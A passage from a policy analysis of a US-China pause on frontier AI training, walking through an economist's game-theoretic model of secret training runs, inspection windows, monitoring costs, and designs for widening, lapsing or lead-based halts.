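
How quickly a party must be able to leave the agreement depends on how quickly a cheater could gain from a secret training run. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calculates this for a leader and a follower that starts six months behind. Most of the inputs are illustrative assumptions, several of them from the AI Futures Project.

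In the model, installed computing power doubles every six months, even during a pause, because countries keep building data centres. Quadrupling computing power only doubles the pace of research, so a country's research capacity doubles once a year.

The follower advances partly through its own research and partly through diffusion, meaning that it learns from the leader's methods and models. Diffusion closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month. It is therefore fast when the gap is wide and slow when the follower has almost caught up. If the follower's own research runs at a constant speed, the time it needs to catch a halted leader is

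*T* = ln(1 + *u*) / *δ*

Here *δ* is the share of the gap that diffusion closes each month, and *u* is the follower's progress from diffusion divided by its progress from its own research, both measured when the leader stops. With *u* = 3.9 and *δ* = 0.132, a follower six months behind needs 12 months to catch up. In the full model, where research accelerates, diffusion closes 10.6% of the gap each month and supplies 81% of the follower's initial progress.

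The 12-month catch-up time is twice what the earlier worked example would give, because there the follower keeps its full pace throughout. Nobody has measured the 81% share. Gan took the 12 months from the AI Futures Project's judgment and calculated the share that would produce it. If Chinese developers depend less on copying, as Chan and beren argued, they would catch up sooner. Catching up would take 7.6 months at a 41% share and 6 months with no diffusion.

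### Why cooperation ends at month 18.9

Suppose both countries now pause and neither cheats. The gap in abilities stays the same, but the follower's computing power keeps growing. A secret run that starts a year into the pause has twice the research capacity of one that starts on the first day, so the follower catches up in 8.6 months instead of 12. The time does not halve because extra computing power speeds up the follower's research but not its copying.

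Gan uses the term "response window" for the time left to detect a secret run and restart. Inspectors who need ten months to find the run would be in time at the start of the pause but too late a year later.

Gan then asks whether both governments would still want the agreement, and gives each possible outcome a value for each country:

| What happens | Value to the country |
|---|---|
| Both pause | 2.5 |
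| It trains secretly and the rival does not respond in time | 3.2 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It waits while the rival trains | 0.6 |

If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get the value of a race. Cheating therefore pays 1.0 with probability *p*, the chance of being caught in time, and 3.2 otherwise. It is no better than complying when

1.0*p* + 3.2(1 − *p*) = 2.5

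which gives *p* ≈ 0.32. A one-in-three chance of timely detection is enough to deter cheating.

If inspectors would detect a secret training run at an average rate of *m* times a month, their chance of finding it within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). For that chance to reach 32%, *m* × *w* must be at least 0.383, so a shorter window requires more intensive monitoring.

Monitoring at intensity *m* lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m*. Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race, so neither country will accept an intensity above 1.5 / 27, or about 0.056. At that intensity, the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.056, or 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that length 18.9 months into the pause.

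| Months into the pause | Months to catch up | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Value of pausing, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.3 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24, the pause is worth less to each country than the 1.0 it would get from racing. Inspectors could still deter cheating, but neither government would pay for them. The agreement fails even though nobody has cheated and the gap has not changed.

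The leader could also cheat by training in secret. For the main result, Gan assumes that the follower always has 12 months to respond to such a run. If growing computing power shortens that window as well, cooperation may end at month 12.4.

Other changes move the date by even more:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation works |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |
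| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Diffusion supplies 41% of the follower's progress | 2.5 |
| No diffusion, and the follower keeps pace through its own research | Never |

These dates depend far too heavily on the example's assumptions to use as forecasts. The direction of the effects is more reliable. A long pause needs inspections that become faster or cheaper over time, and a slow exit clause is especially damaging because it delays the restart. If a country had to give the four months' notice that Finke recommends before it could respond, cooperation in the example would end after about four months, and with 12 months' notice it could not begin.

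The model may overestimate how quickly a follower could catch up by cheating. It assumes the follower can run its full research programme in secret, whereas Plan A would confine training to audited data centres. If hiding left the follower with a sixteenth of its computing power, its research would run at a quarter of the speed, and the simple formula would give a catch-up time of about 21 months. Limits on chip production, which Al Ramiah and colleagues include among their controls, would also delay catch-up, though Beijing would probably resist them.

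In another respect, the model is too optimistic. At the minimum level of monitoring, a secret training run still succeeds 68% of the time. That may deter a government that calculates as Gan assumes, but the Pentagon would hardly accept that risk. Cutting the chance of success to 10% at the start of the pause would take more than three times as much monitoring as either country would pay for.

Fear of AI can also weaken the agreement, because a government that accepts a halt out of fear may be too afraid to restart training if the other side cheats. A snapback deters cheating only if the other side believes the threat to restart. In the scenario from which Gan takes several inputs, a race is so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting, even after discovering a secret run. The threat becomes believable only after about six months of safety research, and cooperation then works from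 month 6.1 to month 10.4.

### What a leader risks by stopping first

In Gan's model, the leader can halt alone for up to 12 months without the follower overtaking it. If it spends that year on safety research, the probability of a global catastrophe falls from 80% in a race to 29%. A mutual pause of the same length lowers it to 27%.

That result depends on the leader, once it reaches the final level of ability, removing the danger from the follower's AI. If the follower's models remain dangerous until it finishes its own development, the one-sided pause reduces the probability only from 99% to 94%. Washington would have to be very confident that it could protect itself from a less careful Chinese project.

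The leader also loses most of its advantage early, because the follower copies fastest at the beginning. In the simple version of the model, the follower closes about two-thirds of the gap in the first six months and the rest in the next six.

A leader that stops first and hopes its rival will join therefore faces a deadline. Suppose the follower keeps training for six months and then agrees to pause. If it started cheating immediately, it would need only six more months to catch up, which is less than the 6.9-month window the agreement requires. In this example, the follower has to join within about five months for a mutual pause to be sustainable. A leader would do better to negotiate reciprocal terms before it stops.

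### Halts that widen or lapse

Several designs fall between a halt for one developer and a worldwide halt. We can compare them using the earlier example, in which A leads B by two months and the Chinese developer C by eight months.

| Design | US lead after six months | Delay before any model passes the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| A stops alone for six months | 6 months | 2 months |
| A stops alone, then everyone in both countries stops at month two | 6 months | 6 months |
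| A stops alone, then only the other American developers stop at month two | 2 months | 6 months |
| All American developers stop, but the halt lapses at month two | 6 months | 2 months |
| All American developers stop until the lead falls to four months | 4 months | 4 months |

A widening halt would begin with A, give other developers two months to accept the same safeguards, and then bind any that had not. If it covers both countries, it leaves the same American lead as stopping A alone but delays the dangerous ability for the full six months. In the earlier two-level game example, 60 senators and Beijing would both accept a six-month lead, so a widening halt might win approval when an immediate worldwide halt would not.

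The strongest objection is that Washington can't widen a halt to China without Beijing's help. Chinese leaders could sign, let C gain two months on A, and then refuse to stop C. Washington would then have to abandon the halt or widen it only at home, which would cut the lead to two months. An agreement could reduce this risk by placing inspectors in both countries before A stopped.

A halt that expires automatically limits the damage if China refuses to join. The United States would stop all its developers for two months and resume if China had not joined. It would lose at most two months of its lead, plus any time it needed to restart. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that a temporary pause could require companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. Companies could keep earning money, and the government could impose the rule with little preparation.

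But a follower that cares mainly about catching up has an incentive to let the deadline pass. It gains two months on the leader without halting its own training, and the leader then resumes training a model that may be no safer than before. The follower may also doubt that the halt will end on time, as Gorbachev's repeated extensions of the Soviet nuclear test halt suggest. A lapsing halt works best when the follower already fears the technology and needs a short time to organise its own halt.

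### Limits tied to the size of the lead

A government could also halt its developers only while their lead exceeded a set minimum. If the United States wanted to stay at least four months ahead, an eight-month lead would allow a four-month halt, and a six-month lead would allow a two-month one. If Chinese developers slowed down, the halt could last longer, even without a treaty.

The AI Futures Project proposes a more flexible version for American law. Outside assessors would estimate the risk from each company, and the government would set a maximum, starting at the level the United States could achieve alone while staying ahead of China. The government could lower the maximum if China adopted similar rules and raise it if China sped up. In the group's example, full-speed development carries a 75% chance of an irreversible AI takeover, and the rule reduces this to about 40%.

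Gan finds that a risk limit can backfire when a rival keeps racing. In Gan's test, a monthly ceiling on risk raised the global probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because it slowed the leader mostly near the end, when models were most dangerous and the follower could catch up. Requiring American companies to devote a quarter of their computing to safety and only 5% to improving their models lowered the probability to 41%. The ceiling did not loosen as China approached, so the result is weaker evidence against the AI Futures Project's version, but it shows that the timing of a slowdown can matter as much as its length.

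The size of the lead is also hard to measure. Estimates range from four to eight months, so a rule that protects a four-month lead could allow anything from no halt to a four-month halt. Beijing could prolong an American halt by hiding its best models, while American companies could shorten it by exaggerating Chinese progress. Even if the lead could be measured accurately, the rule would let developers take the greatest risks when the race was closest, however dangerous their models had become.
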